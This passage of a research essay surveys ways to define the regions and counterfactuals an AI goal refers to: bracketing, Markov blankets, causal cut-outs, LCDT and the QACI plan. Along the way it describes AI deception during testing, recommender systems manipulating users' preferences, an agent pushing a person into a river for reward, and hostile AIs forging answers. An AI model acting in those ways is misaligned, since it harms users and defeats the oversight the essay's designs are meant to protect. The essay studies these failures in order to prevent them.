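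People would be a natural choice of location, since they are what an altruist cares about. But small changes in when couples conceive determine who is born, so almost any act changes which people will exist. Jesse Clifton points out that the happy people who would exist only after one act form a group in its favour, while those who would exist only after the other form an opposing group, so top-down bracketing gives no verdict. Clifton thinks using regions of space and time has a much better chance of guiding action, though he regrets that "spacetime locations don't seem morally relevant!"

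### The person-centred defence

Impartial Partially (2026), a pseudonymous writer, defends the bottom-up rule and the use of people as locations in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*. The paper argues that an altruist's reasons come from individuals, so the altruist should consider how each person fares before adding anything up. If the three villages are three people, the first would object to B, while the other two have no grounds to object to either option. On this view A is the right choice, and statewise dominance fails because it pools people before considering what each has at stake. This also answers DiGiovanni's worry about arbitrary divisions, since the boundaries between people do not depend on the verdict anyone wants.

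The essay supports this with an example from Kagan, in which an infinite line of people have welfare levels of …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … and everyone could be 100 units better off. The set of levels would be the same afterwards, so a method that ignores who has which level finds no improvement, even though every person gains. The example shows that identities can matter when value is infinite, but not that an altruist should ignore someone whose prospects are unclear. Impartial Partially agrees that the second claim needs a separate argument.

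The essay also disputes one of Wilkinson's cases, in which either every second person or every fifth person in an infinite line will die. Wilkinson thinks the first outcome is worse because the deaths are more densely packed. Impartial Partially sets aside the people who would die either way, such as the tenth and twentieth, and those who are safe either way. This leaves two infinite groups, one threatened by each option, and the writer sees no overall reason to save one rather than the other.

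Clifton praised the essay's argument but raised the problem of people who might never exist. Suppose a woman called Alice will have a happy life if the agent chooses A and will not exist if it chooses B. If not existing counts as zero for her, she favours A. But so many possible people would favour each option that the total would probably be unclear again. Impartial Partially replied that an altruist should not expect a verdict when huge numbers of people have opposing reasons.

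DiGiovanni agreed that a lack of guidance would not make bracketing a bad moral theory, but said it did count against the essay's claim to preserve "principled impartial action guidance". The writer then narrowed the claim, saying that bracketing gives verdicts in exactly those cases where an altruist plausibly has guidance to find. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether any real choice is such a case.

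Another reader described an act that gives the agent a tasty snack, leaves broken glass that will probably injure someone in a century, and has large but unclear effects on the distant future. Those effects might compensate the injured person, so bottom-up bracketing leaves that person out and recommends the snack. Impartial Partially answered that someone whose overall prospects are unclear has no welfare-based preference about the glass, and that ordinary duties not to injure people forbid the act anyway. A third reader, Jim Buhler, noted that nobody knows whether a snack improves the eater's life as a whole either, so if a location is an entire lifetime, the rule may have to leave out the eater too.

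### Whether unclear effects count for nothing

Every form of bracketing assumes that an unclear comparison gives no reason for either option. The philosopher Brian Hedden denies this. He argues that when neither option is better for someone and the two aren't equally good for them either, a benefit to another person need not decide the choice, because "there was no tie to be broken". Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden presupposes one way of weighing reasons. DiGiovanni himself had doubted in 2025 that a verdict from bracketing is as morally urgent as one reached when the other effects cancel out.

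Impartial Partially treats cluelessness about long-term effects as little different from an exact balance between good and bad ones. If a donation's long-term effects had exactly equal chances of being enormously good or equally bad, most people would ignore them and save the child's life. But any added benefit would tip an exact balance, and it may not resolve cluelessness. In the repaired donation case, doubling the value of the child's life from 10 to 20 puts Against Malaria between −50 and 40, while Make-A-Wish stays at 6. It's still unclear which donation is better, so bracketing needs a justification that doesn't rely on cases where effects cancel.

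The case also depends on how clueless people are about distant consequences. Kollin and colleagues think that bracketing favours helping people now over trying to shape the far future. Greaves and MacAskill, who hold that effects on the far future matter most, doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities is wide enough to defeat their view. For example, they think that under any reasonable probabilities, spending $100 on reducing risks from AI would save more than 0.001 lives in expectation.

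Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident and cite Simon Friederich's examples of precautions that could backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone make a weapon. But if Greaves and MacAskill are right about even one such project, its effects on the far future are clear enough to count, and top-down bracketing would let them outweigh the benefits of the nets.

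## Whether Markov blankets can mark the region

Bracketing can favour either charity, depending on how a modeller divides the world into locations. Any goal about a region faces the same difficulty, unless something in the world favours one boundary over another. The best-developed candidate for this is a Markov blanket, which makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside. A cell membrane looks like a natural example, since events outside a cell affect its interior through the membrane.

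### Critch's definition

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) defines boundaries in a way that covers cell membranes, fences around yards and national borders. Critch represents the world as a Markov chain, a process in which the future depends on the past only through the present. The state W includes every detail of the world at a given moment, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. The model leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but Critch doesn't think this makes the concept useless.

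He divides W into four parts, which together cover everything without overlapping:

- V, the viscera, is the inside of the system.
- A, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the viscera mainly control, such as a person's hands.
- P, the passive boundary, is the part that the environment mainly controls, such as a person's retinas.
- E, the environment, is everything else.

V′, A′, P′ and E′ are the same parts one step later. If the boundary is perfect, V′ and A′ depend on V, A and P but not directly on E, and P′ and E′ depend on A, P and E but not directly on V. An outside event can then affect the viscera only by changing P first.

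Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks in each direction:

Infiltration = Agg Mut((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg Mut((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

Mut(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the average number of bits that Y provides about X to someone who already knows Z. Agg combines the figures for all the time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. If infiltration is zero, predicting the inside one step ahead requires no boundary conditions other than V, A and P.

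### A leak of 0.05 bits

Suppose P and E are independent fair coin tosses, with new tosses at every step, and A never changes. V′ copies E with probability 0.1 and copies P otherwise.

Someone who knows only P will expect V′ to match it. It fails to match only if V′ copies E and E differs from P, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The remaining uncertainty is h(0.05), where h is binary entropy:

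h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Someone who also knows E has no uncertainty when E and P agree. When they differ, which happens half the time, the uncertainty is h(0.1). Infiltration is the amount by which knowing E reduces uncertainty:

h(0.05) − h(0.1)/2 ≈ 0.286 − 0.234 ≈ 0.052 bits per step

Low infiltration limits the average error of a local prediction. Pinsker's inequality implies that if infiltration in one step is I bits, ignoring E changes the probability of any event inside the region by at most √(I × ln 2 / 2) on average. In this example the limit is about 0.13. The actual error is 0.05, because someone who ignores E gives V′ a 0.95 chance of matching P, when the true chance is either 1 or 0.9.

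But bits don't measure importance. Learning whether the house is on fire may provide no more bits than learning whether a curtain is open. The choice of Agg can also hide a rare leak. If one bit gets through once in 1,000 steps and nothing does otherwise, the average is 0.001 bits, though the maximum is 1.

### Boundaries that decisions maintain

Critch's definition of a living system adds that the system must make decisions that preserve its boundary. A decision rule takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for V′ and A′. Since the rule ignores E, it can describe the system perfectly only if there is no infiltration. One of Critch's suggested measures of a rule's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts another. With this measure, the average error in each step is

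infiltration + divergence from the best rule that ignores E

A better rule can reduce the second term but not the first. Critch counts a system as surviving as long as its decision rule still describes it well.

This lets him distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. When two paramecia exchange DNA, material passes through both membranes. If each cell opens its membrane according to its own decision rule, neither has violated the other's boundary.

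Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, agreed with most of the proposal but thought it unrealistic to divide the boundary neatly into A and P. Critch suggested using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to decide whether V or E has more control over each feature. Garrabrant granted that a definition could force every feature into one category, but he doubted that the categories were natural, because some features might seem to be under the control of both sides and others under the control of neither.

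Another reader pointed out that some boundaries form and disappear gradually, as when a baby grows inside its mother. This reader preferred to ask which boundaries would be effective for a particular goal and situation. A person choosing a region for a goal can ask the same question, then use infiltration to check how well the region is sealed.

### The same leak under different histories

Infiltration depends on how the system works and on which histories are likely. In the coin example, suppose V′ still copies E with probability 0.1, but P and E are no longer independent.

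| How often P matches E | Infiltration per step |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.052 bits |
| 90% | 0.034 bits |
| 99% | 0.007 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

The leak is just as large in the last row as in the first. The measure misses it because anyone who knows P already knows E. If something later caused E to differ from P, the inside would sometimes follow E, and a prediction based on P would be wrong.

A similar problem arises in Lenia, a family of computer simulations in which some patterns glide across the screen like small organisms. If a glider never meets anything, many arbitrary ways of dividing its world will show little infiltration. Adding obstacles and bullets would rule out most of these divisions, but someone has to decide which hazards to add and how often they occur. Critch's model includes a starting distribution over worlds, which would settle both, but nobody knows that distribution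 for the real world.

A modeller can avoid this problem by using a causal model to ask what would happen to V′ if someone changed E while holding V, A and P fixed, instead of observing how V′ varies with E. The answer is the same in every row of the table because the mechanism is the same. However, the modeller then has to know the mechanism, which observations alone may not reveal.

Critch speculates that respect for boundaries could help very different beings cooperate, because the definition of a boundary uses only information and causation. The beings could therefore agree on where a boundary lies without having the same preferences. But they may still disagree about where it lies if they expect different histories.

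### Eisenstat's moving agent

In November 2023, Abram Demski published an objection from Sam Eisenstat, another researcher who works on the theory of agents. A Markov blanket is usually a fixed set of nodes in a causal graph. If the graph represents the physical world, each node stands for a place at a particular time. Suppose a grasshopper jumps left if it hears a noise on its right, and otherwise jumps right, so that a second later it could be in either of two patches of grass. A blanket around the left patch misses the grasshopper in some histories, and a blanket around both patches always includes grass that isn't part of it, so no fixed set of nodes contains exactly the grasshopper in every history.

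Learning the actual outcome doesn't help identify a Markov blanket, because a blanket depends on the probabilities before anyone learns the values of the variables. Once someone knows all the values, every variable is trivially independent of every other, so any set would count as a blanket.

A modeller could draw a graph with a single node for the grasshopper, wherever it is, but would already need to know how to pick out the grasshopper, which is what the blanket was supposed to help with.

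The AI safety researcher John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside independent of the outside, not just a set of nodes. For example, "the temperature of the grasshopper's surface" has a value in each history, even though the surface's location varies between histories. Demski agreed and added a note to his essay that its argument had relied on an unnecessary assumption. Critch's definition already allows for this, because his boundary state is a function of the state of the whole world.

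Demski still saw a drawback, because Critch uses the direction of causation to distinguish perceptions from actions, and a variable computed from the whole world may not fit into any causal graph. For example, raising the temperature of the grasshopper's surface by one degree means heating the left patch in some histories and the right patch in others. Even in one place, there are many ways to raise the average temperature, and they may have different effects. One commenter suggested using a simplified causal model in which every intervention corresponds to interventions in the detailed physical model. Where such a model exists, it would restore the missing causal structure.

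Wentworth's reply also applies to Shimi's goal of keeping a movable room warm. "The temperature of this room" could belong to a Markov blanket, but someone still has to specify how to identify the room in each history.

### One moment, one step or a whole path

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has gone furthest in treating Markov blankets as the boundaries of real things. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) attempts a theory of every "thing" that can be statistically distinguished from other things, from quantum particles to large objects. Whether real things have blankets depends partly on which variables must be independent, and when.

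*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) explains that this literature usually requires the inside and outside at a given moment to be independent, conditional on the boundary at that moment. The paper objects that this excludes some ordinary memories. Suppose a woman sees whether lightning has split a tree and then closes her eyes. Her memory still matches the tree, but her eyes and muscles, which form her boundary, no longer carry any information about it. Her memory and the tree are therefore not independent given the state of her boundary.

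*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) instead uses the boundary's whole path through time. This path includes the moment when light from the tree reached her eyes, so it does screen off her memory from the tree. Critch's measures also give the right answer, because V already includes her memory at the start of each later step.

Critch's measures can fail in a different case, when the inside and outside share a cause. Suppose a new coin toss at each step determines both V′ and E′. The inside and outside then always match, but infiltration and exfiltration are both zero because neither side's present state provides information about the other side's next state. Critch's causal diagram excludes a shared toss like this, but his two measures can't detect one.

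| Example | Independent at one moment? | Do Critch's measures find a leak? | Independent over whole paths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the tree | No | No | Yes |
| V′ sometimes copies E | Yes | Yes | No |
| One toss sets V′ and E′ | No | No | No |

The coin example from earlier passes the single-moment test because E changes at every step. By the time V′ has copied E, the environment has a new and unrelated value.

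The single-moment condition is also hard for realistic systems to meet. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and Tschantz, 2021) examines weakly connected linear systems, which are among the simplest that could have a boundary, and finds that the condition requires perception and action to be symmetrical in a way that is highly unusual for living things. *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) traces the appeal of blankets to networks without loops or time. An organism and its surroundings, by contrast, constantly affect each other, which creates correlations throughout both.

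These results are less of a problem for blankets over whole paths. If the inside and outside never affect each other directly and have independent sources of noise, their paths are independent given the boundary's path. A goal about what happens in a region over a period needs a blanket over paths, because the goal's boundary conditions include everything that crosses the boundary during that period.

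### A blanket for every division

Rosas and colleagues also show how to construct a boundary between any two parts of a system, such as a house and a street. They group together the possible pasts of the house that lead to the same predictions about what the street will do next, given the street's own past. If the house affects the street only through smoke from its chimney, two pasts belong in the same group whenever they lead to the same smoke. The group that contains the house's past so far is the house's active boundary. Grouping the street's pasts by what they predict about the house gives the passive boundary.

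They call the pair a causal blanket, and prove that every two-part system has exactly one, apart from differences in labelling, even if the system isn't in a steady state. But if every division has a causal blanket, even one that groups half the house with half the street, then having one can't show that a division is good.

The quality of the division still varies. Rosas and colleagues measure it by the information that the two parts' next states share after accounting for both parts' entire pasts:

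Mut(X′; Y′ | past of X, past of Y)

This measure is zero if the causal blanket accounts for all the interaction. In the example where one toss sets both V′ and E′, it is one bit per step, so it detects what infiltration and exfiltration miss. It could help in comparing possible regions, though a high value may also come from measuring the system too infrequently. Causal blankets are also designed around prediction, and when part of the system is hidden from the observer, they may give wrong answers about what an intervention would do.

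### Blankets in the world and blankets in models

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that Friston's followers confuse two ideas. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a set of variables in a model that helps with calculations. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary between a system and its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues accept that Friston blankets might be philosophically useful, but think these blankets need extra assumptions that the mathematics doesn't justify.

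Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is an early simulation of Friston's in which particles move through a fluid and gather into a blob. Friston drew a network of the particles' interactions, took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside, and worked out their Markov blanket, which surrounded them on the screen like a membrane. But he had chosen the size of the inside himself, and he had counted only electrochemical influences, although the particles also exerted Newtonian forces on one another. Because the forces acted only over short distances, Bruineberg and colleagues don't find it surprising that the blanket surrounded the inside.

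They also consider the knee-jerk reflex. Spinal neurons can make a patient's leg kick when a doctor taps the knee with a hammer or when the patient's brain sends a command. If the brain's command is the inside, its blanket includes the spinal neurons, because the command affects them, and the hammer, because the hammer affects the same neurons. The doctor's hammer is then part of the patient's boundary. If the spinal neurons are the inside instead, the blanket includes anything else that might move the leg, such as another person kicking it.

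This example is a bigger problem for a theory of what an organism is than for a goal about a region. The hammer is in the first blanket only because it is another cause of the inside's effects, and boundary conditions leave out such causes. Predicting the spinal neurons requires the hammer and the brain's command, and neither has to be part of the patient. But Bruineberg and colleagues also point out that a blanket's location depends on the model's level of detail. A finer model would put the tendon between the hammer and the neurons, and the tendon would then replace the hammer as a boundary condition.

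The journal published 35 commentaries on the paper. Kathryn Nave (2022) argued that organisms don't have stable blankets, whatever else might, because they continually destroy and rebuild their own boundaries. Another commentator replied that a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to supply just one boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions doesn't make a boundary arbitrary or a mere modelling tool. In *The Emperor Is Naked*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) responded by asking whether Friston blankets are more than Pearl blankets, what their use implies about reality, and what they can explain. They ended by criticising the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and Friston's wider theory.

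Someone who writes down a goal doesn't need to settle this dispute. They can pick a house, a cell or a city because they care about it, and then measure how well its edge separates it from the rest of the world. The dispute matters more if they want a program to find the region from data.

### Finding moving blankets in data

In the online discussion of Eisenstat's objection, Beck pointed out that blankets can move, but that every node has one. Another criterion is therefore needed to decide which blankets belong to objects. In their 2025 paper, Beck and Ramstead choose the blankets that give the simplest accurate description of the whole system.

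Their algorithm takes measurements of many small elements, such as particles, and labels each element at each moment as inside, boundary or outside. An element can change its label, but it can't switch directly between inside and outside. A few hidden variables summarise what each group is doing. The algorithm assumes that these variables change according to linear equations, in which the inside and the outside affect each other only through the boundary.

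The algorithm begins with a guess and repeatedly improves the labels, the hidden variables and the equations. Its score rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and reported the run with the best score.

They tested it on four simulations, including Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end sends another out at the other. Another simulation was a flame travelling along a fuse, and a third was the Lorenz attractor, the path of a point that circles one centre for a while and then switches unpredictably to another.

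| Simulation | Inside | Boundary | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cradle, most common result | Moving balls | Balls in the middle of a collision | Resting balls |
| Cradle, next most common | Moving balls on one end | Resting balls | Moving balls on the other end |
| Fuse | Flame | Front and back of the flame | Burned and unburned fuse |
| Lorenz attractor | Path around one centre | Path between the centres | Path around the other centre |

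An older method that used fixed blankets found a single object around the cradle's middle ball, no matter which balls were moving. The new algorithm's labels followed the motion and matched the ways people tend to see the cradle. The algorithm also followed the flame along the fuse until the flame went out, which answers the common objection that Markov blankets can't describe a flame because its material keeps changing.

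The fourth simulation was a version of Lenia in which scattered particles form something like a cell, with a membrane and a nucleus. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm found five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It also reassigned eight of the particles back and forth between objects.

The algorithm can therefore follow something that moves, but it doesn't always pick out what a person would want a goal to be about. In the cradle's most common result, "the object" is whichever balls are moving, so an agent with the goal of bringing the object to rest would succeed only by making it cease to exist. In the cell simulation, the membrane became a different object when it developed rotating arms, so a goal about the simple membrane would no longer refer to anything, even though the cell was still there.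 In some runs on the fuse, the algorithm labelled the burned part as the object, though these runs had lower scores.

Beck and Ramstead consider labels good if they help with prediction and compress the data, and don't claim that the labels have any metaphysical significance. But they warn against relying on this version of the algorithm for prediction. It treats the effects of nonlinear behaviour as noise, and its labels quickly become uninformative when no new data arrives. This is a serious limitation for an agent, which has to predict where the region will be after each action it might take.

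### When requirements move the boundary

Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, adds a designer's requirements to Beck and Ramstead's algorithm. The new score still rewards a good fit to the data but also penalises boundaries that don't meet those requirements.

Possati simulated a cup as 30 points from bottom to top, with seven measurements at each point, including temperature and wall thickness. He ran the algorithm twice on the same data for a double-walled cup with an outer surface of about 31 °C, using a different set of requirements each time. The requirements for an espresso cup, which included an outer surface between 40 and 55 °C, produced a boundary of three points. The requirements for a travel mug, which included an outer surface between 22 and 38 °C, produced a boundary of 21 points.

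In another test, the cup had a single wall with an outer surface of about 83 °C. Possati raised the target temperature from 25 to 80 °C in small steps without changing the cup. The boundary contained two points for every target up to 76 °C, but 11 at 80 °C. At the lower targets, adding another hot point made the mismatch worse, so the algorithm kept the boundary as small as it could. The requirements determined the boundary when the data did not show where it was.

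Possati presents the simulations as an illustration of the theory, not empirical evidence, and the jump follows from how he constructed the score. The method may suit a designer who has not yet decided what kind of object to make, but it would be a poor way to choose the region for a goal. An agent told to keep the cup's surface below 40 °C could improve its score by no longer counting the hot parts as surface. A region can move with the thing it is about, but the rule for locating it must not depend on whether the agent is achieving its goal.

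## Whether counterfactuals can be confined to a region

To choose between actions, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each one. It will take only one, so the other answers are counterfactuals, meaning claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose the agent's goal concerns a room. If the agent had acted differently there, things outside the room might have changed too, and might then have affected the room. The agent can ignore the rest of the world only if the room and its edge are enough to work out what would happen in the room under each action.

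### Changing one part of a causal graph

The computer scientist Judea Pearl answers counterfactual questions by changing one part of a causal model. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines his intervention do(X = x) as replacing the equation for X with the constant x. The other equations stay the same.

In the gas grill example, everything is on and the knob is at 3, so the meat comes out well done. To find out what would have happened if the gas level had been 0, we replace "Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob" with "Gas level = 0" and recalculate. There is no flame and the meat is raw, but the knob is still at 3. A cook who observed a gas level of 0 would conclude that the knob was off or the gas disconnected. The intervention doesn't support that conclusion, because it cuts the arrows leading into the gas level.

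If the model includes chance events, Pearl's method starts by inferring which ones occurred. Suppose a gust can blow out the flame, and the meat came out raw even though everything was switched on. The cook infers that there was a gust and keeps it in the counterfactual, so the meat would also have been raw with the knob at 2.

This calculation can stay inside a region R if no chain of arrows leads from the changed variable X out of R and back in. We can then change X, hold the boundary conditions at their actual values, and get exact answers for R. If there is such a chain, the answers may be wrong. For example, let R be the flame and the meat over half an hour, and suppose that a neighbour turns off the knob whenever she smells unburned gas. If the flame had gone out, she would have turned off the gas, and pressing the igniter again would have done nothing. Someone who held the gas level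 at its actual values would wrongly predict that the flame would relight.

### Altering one place at one time

The philosopher Tim Maudlin has a similar method that uses the laws of physics instead of a causal graph. We take the state of the world at one time, change it in one place to make the supposition true, leave the rest alone, and apply the laws to find out what happens next. To ask what would have happened if someone had struck a match at noon, we change only the match and the hand that holds it.

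David Lewis analyzed counterfactuals by comparing whole worlds. On his account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when, among the worlds where A happens, C happens in those most similar to ours. The most similar worlds avoid large and widespread violations of our laws of nature, and match ours exactly over as much of space and time as possible. Lewis allowed a small violation, which he called a miracle, if it kept the past the same.

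A well-known objection to Lewis concerned the claim that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a war. A world in which the wire failed and nothing happened seems more similar to ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied that pressing the button would have left traces even then, such as a fingerprint, a memory and light escaping through the window. Removing them all so that the world exactly matched ours again would take a large miracle. His answer therefore depends on traces spread across the world, whereas Maudlin's recipe applies the laws to the altered state.

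Both approaches can leave it unclear what to change. Suppose a light is on exactly when two switches are in the same position, and both are now up. Moving one switch is the smallest change and turns the light off, but moving both leaves it on, and many people hesitate to say that the light would be off if the switches were not both up. Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* discusses this kind of problem for similarity-based theories and finds a general difficulty for intervention-based theories too. An agent comparing its own actions has less trouble, because each action specifies most of the change.

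Maudlin's recipe changes only one place but starts from the state of the whole world at one moment. A simple model can show how much of that state is needed for counterfactuals about a region.

### A row of 101 cells

A cellular automaton is a set of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. Suppose the cells form a very long row and each is either on or off. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so an influence can travel at most one cell per step. Let the region be 101 consecutive cells.

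Someone who knows only the initial state of these cells can't work out the next value of either end cell, because each has an unknown neighbour. Two more cells become unknown at each step, so after t steps the initial state determines only 101 − 2t of them, which is 61 after 20 steps, one after 50, and none after 51. If they also know the history of the two cells just outside, they can work out all 101 cells for as long as that history lasts. The initial state and the two outside histories are the region's boundary conditions.

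Now suppose we flip the middle cell at the start and hold the outside histories fixed. The change takes at least 50 steps to reach the end cells and 51 to reach the cells just outside. At step 51, the end cells depend on the outside cells as they were at step 50, when the recorded histories are still correct. At step 52, they depend on the outside cells at step 51, which the flip might have changed. So the answer is exact through step 51 and may be wrong from step 52. Any error then moves inward by at most one cell per step.

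| Cell | First step at which the answer may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Either end cell | 52 |
| A cell 25 places from the middle | 77 |
| The middle cell | 102 |

Whether an error appears depends on the rule. If a cell turns on when an odd number of the three cells it depends on are on, the change never stops spreading, and both end cells are certain to be wrong at step 52. If each cell instead copies the majority of the three, and every cell is off at the start, the flipped cell turns off again at the next step without affecting any others, so the recorded histories stay correct forever.

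A larger region postpones the problem. To get all 101 cells right through step 100, we could record the histories just outside a region of 151 cells, which adds 25 cells on each side. Without any outside histories, we would need the initial state of 301 cells.

### Domains of dependence in physics

In relativity, the speed of light has the same role as the limit of one cell per step. A region's state at one moment determines a set of events called its domain of dependence. For a ball of space, this domain shrinks inward at the speed of light, just as the 101 cells shrank to one. If a room extends three metres from its centre in every direction, its present state determines nothing beyond the next 10 nanoseconds.

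A prediction of what happens in a room can be extended for as long as there is a record of everything that crosses the walls. But if something at the centre of the room had been different, light could carry the difference to the walls in 10 nanoseconds. After that, whatever comes back through the walls might differ from the record. To guarantee that the record would still hold a day after a change at the centre, the walls would have to be 26 billion kilometres away, more than five times the distance to Neptune. Under Newton's theory of gravity, no finite region is large enough for such a guarantee, because moving a mass instantly changes its pull everywhere.

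Ordinary counterfactuals about a room therefore assume, as an approximation, that whatever leaves the room won't make an important difference to what comes back. This is reasonable if someone drops a cup, but not if a fire starts, because the fire brigade would come. Even a perfect Markov blanket doesn't help, because it only rules out influences that bypass the boundary, and the fire brigade comes in through it.

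*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) offers a framework that could make the approximation explicit. The framework assigns joint probabilities to the actual world and an alternative, without requiring an intervention to connect them. A modeller could use it to specify how likely the street outside is to be the same in both worlds. Holding the outside fixed is the special case in which the two streets are certain to match.

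### Path-specific objectives

Some designs for AI agents limit which effects count in a counterfactual. The designer edits the causal model that the agent uses to compare its actions, to leave out some of their real effects. The edited model is a causal cut-out.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt use this method to protect "delicate" parts of the world, meaning those for which it is hard to write a good reward and which an agent could easily harm if it had a reason to. Their main example is people's preferences, which a system that recommends articles could manipulate to make clicks easier to predict.

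Let Z be the delicate part, a the action under consideration, and ā a harmless default action. The agent scores a by the utility that would result if it took a but Z developed as it would have done after ā:

score(a) = U(a, Z under ā)

This cuts the arrows into Z from the agent's action and from the rest of the environment. An agent has an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that variable to its utility. No such chain now passes through Z, so the agent has no incentive to control it. The arrows out of Z remain, so the agent can still respond to people's preferences.

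One of the paper's tests involves an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person would stay on the short path whatever it did, so it sees nothing to gain from pushing and takes the long path. It can still believe that pushing would move the person, because it uses the assumption only to score plans. When Farquhar and colleagues made this agent act randomly a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident. It then took the short path, since the person was no longer in the way.

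The main objection is that the agent ignores effects on Z that still happen, whereas low-impact designs try to limit them. In a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, path-specific objectives didn't reduce accuracy much, and they slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes. The method is safe only if Z is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues consider proving stability an open problem.

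Experiments also cannot measure the score over more than one time step without further assumptions, because parts of the environment would have to respond to a along one path and to ā along another. The designer has to simulate or estimate how Z would have developed.

### LCDT

Hubinger and Shimi propose a more drastic cut in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. Before an agent using LCDT (lonely causal decision theory) compares its actions, it cuts the last link in every path from its decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. It therefore assumes that nothing it does will change what any agent decides.

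The agent still needs a prediction of those decisions, so it averages over what it expected itself to do. Suppose a person opens a door 90 per cent of the time if the agent asks and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't, and the agent expected to ask half the time. Its probability that the door will open is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The agent uses this figure whether or not it asks, so it sees no point in asking. Hubinger and Shimi accept this drawback because deception also works by influencing other agents' decisions. An agent that thinks it can't influence anyone has no reason to behave well during testing in order to misbehave later. They would use such agents mainly to simulate people, which doesn't require influencing anyone.

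A reader objected that the cut can leave the agent with contradictory beliefs. Suppose a person is flying a kite and the agent considers burning it. The agent can predict that the kite will be gone, but it can't use this to predict what the person will do. It may then be 99 per cent sure that the kite no longer exists and 80 per cent sure that the person is still flying it. Another reader pictured the person making the motions of flying a kite with a loose string.

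Hubinger was willing to accept this, because the contradiction arises only when the agent makes a decision, and it doesn't affect what the agent learns about the world. The first reader replied that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it would assume that its future self would carry on as before. This problem is serious for an agent that acts among people, but less so for one that only simulates them.

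Manipulation is also possible despite the cut. An agent that predicts which of two buttons a person will press could swap the wires behind them, controlling the result without influencing the person's decision. LCDT also depends on a model that labels every agent as an agent. If the model represents a human as a collection of neurons, none of which is labeled an agent, LCDT cuts no causal links and gives no protection.

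### The question-answer interval

Tamsin Leake, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a goal that refers to a short period before the AI exists. Leake calls this period a question-answer counterfactual interval in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*. At its start, a computer generates a large random file, and a user reads it. If the file had contained a question instead of noise, the user would have spent about a week on an answer and saved it in another file. The AI has to work out what that answer would have been.

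The question might be how to score the actions the AI could take. If a week isn't enough, the user's answer can request another interval and pass notes to it. The AI then looks for an action that scores well according to the final answer.

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, define the change much as Maudlin would. One program splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and another puts the state back together with a different file of the same length. The changed world then runs forward under the laws of physics until a signed answer appears. The definition gives more weight to simpler programs and looks for the earliest matching answers so that later forgeries count for less.

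The design prevents the AI from influencing what the user would have answered, because the real interval ends before the AI starts. The AI needn't believe anything false, but its goal doesn't cover anything the user comes to want afterwards, unless the answer provides for it.

The interval is short but not confined in space. Over a week the user might read the news, phone a friend or fall ill, and the definition doesn't hold the outside world fixed. By the reasoning used for the row of cells, an exact answer could depend on anything within a light-week of the computer. Leake and Persson's mathematics goes further, starting from possible initial states of the whole universe. Leake expects a capable AI to make good guesses without computing this, as people do when they guess what a friend is thinking. *The formal goal is a pointer* likewise argues that a goal only has to point firmly to human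 values and that the AI can work out the details.

That reply addresses how much computation is needed, but the pointer could still pick out the wrong thing. The programs might find the file or the answer in the wrong place, and Leake worries especially about hostile AIs or alien intelligences planting false copies. Someone might also launch a dangerous AI during the counterfactual week, which Leake lists as an unsolved problem. Both dangers come from outside the room where the user is writing.

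### When the past would have been different

All these methods change something without changing its causes. If we flip the middle cell at step 20, the new value violates the automaton's rule. We could instead obey the rule and ask what else would have had to be different. The middle cell at step 20 depends on 41 cells at step 0, so at least one of those 41 must have had another value. The middle cell at step 51 depends on 103 cells at step 0. Two of those lie outside the region, and the difference might be in one of them.

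Questions like this are called backtracking counterfactuals. The further back they go, the more of the world may have to change. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* treats them and interventions as suited to different tasks. Backtracking is useful for diagnosis, as when a mechanic works out what must have happened for an engine to fail. When an agent is deciding what to do, it normally wants to know what its action will cause, so an intervention seems the better tool.

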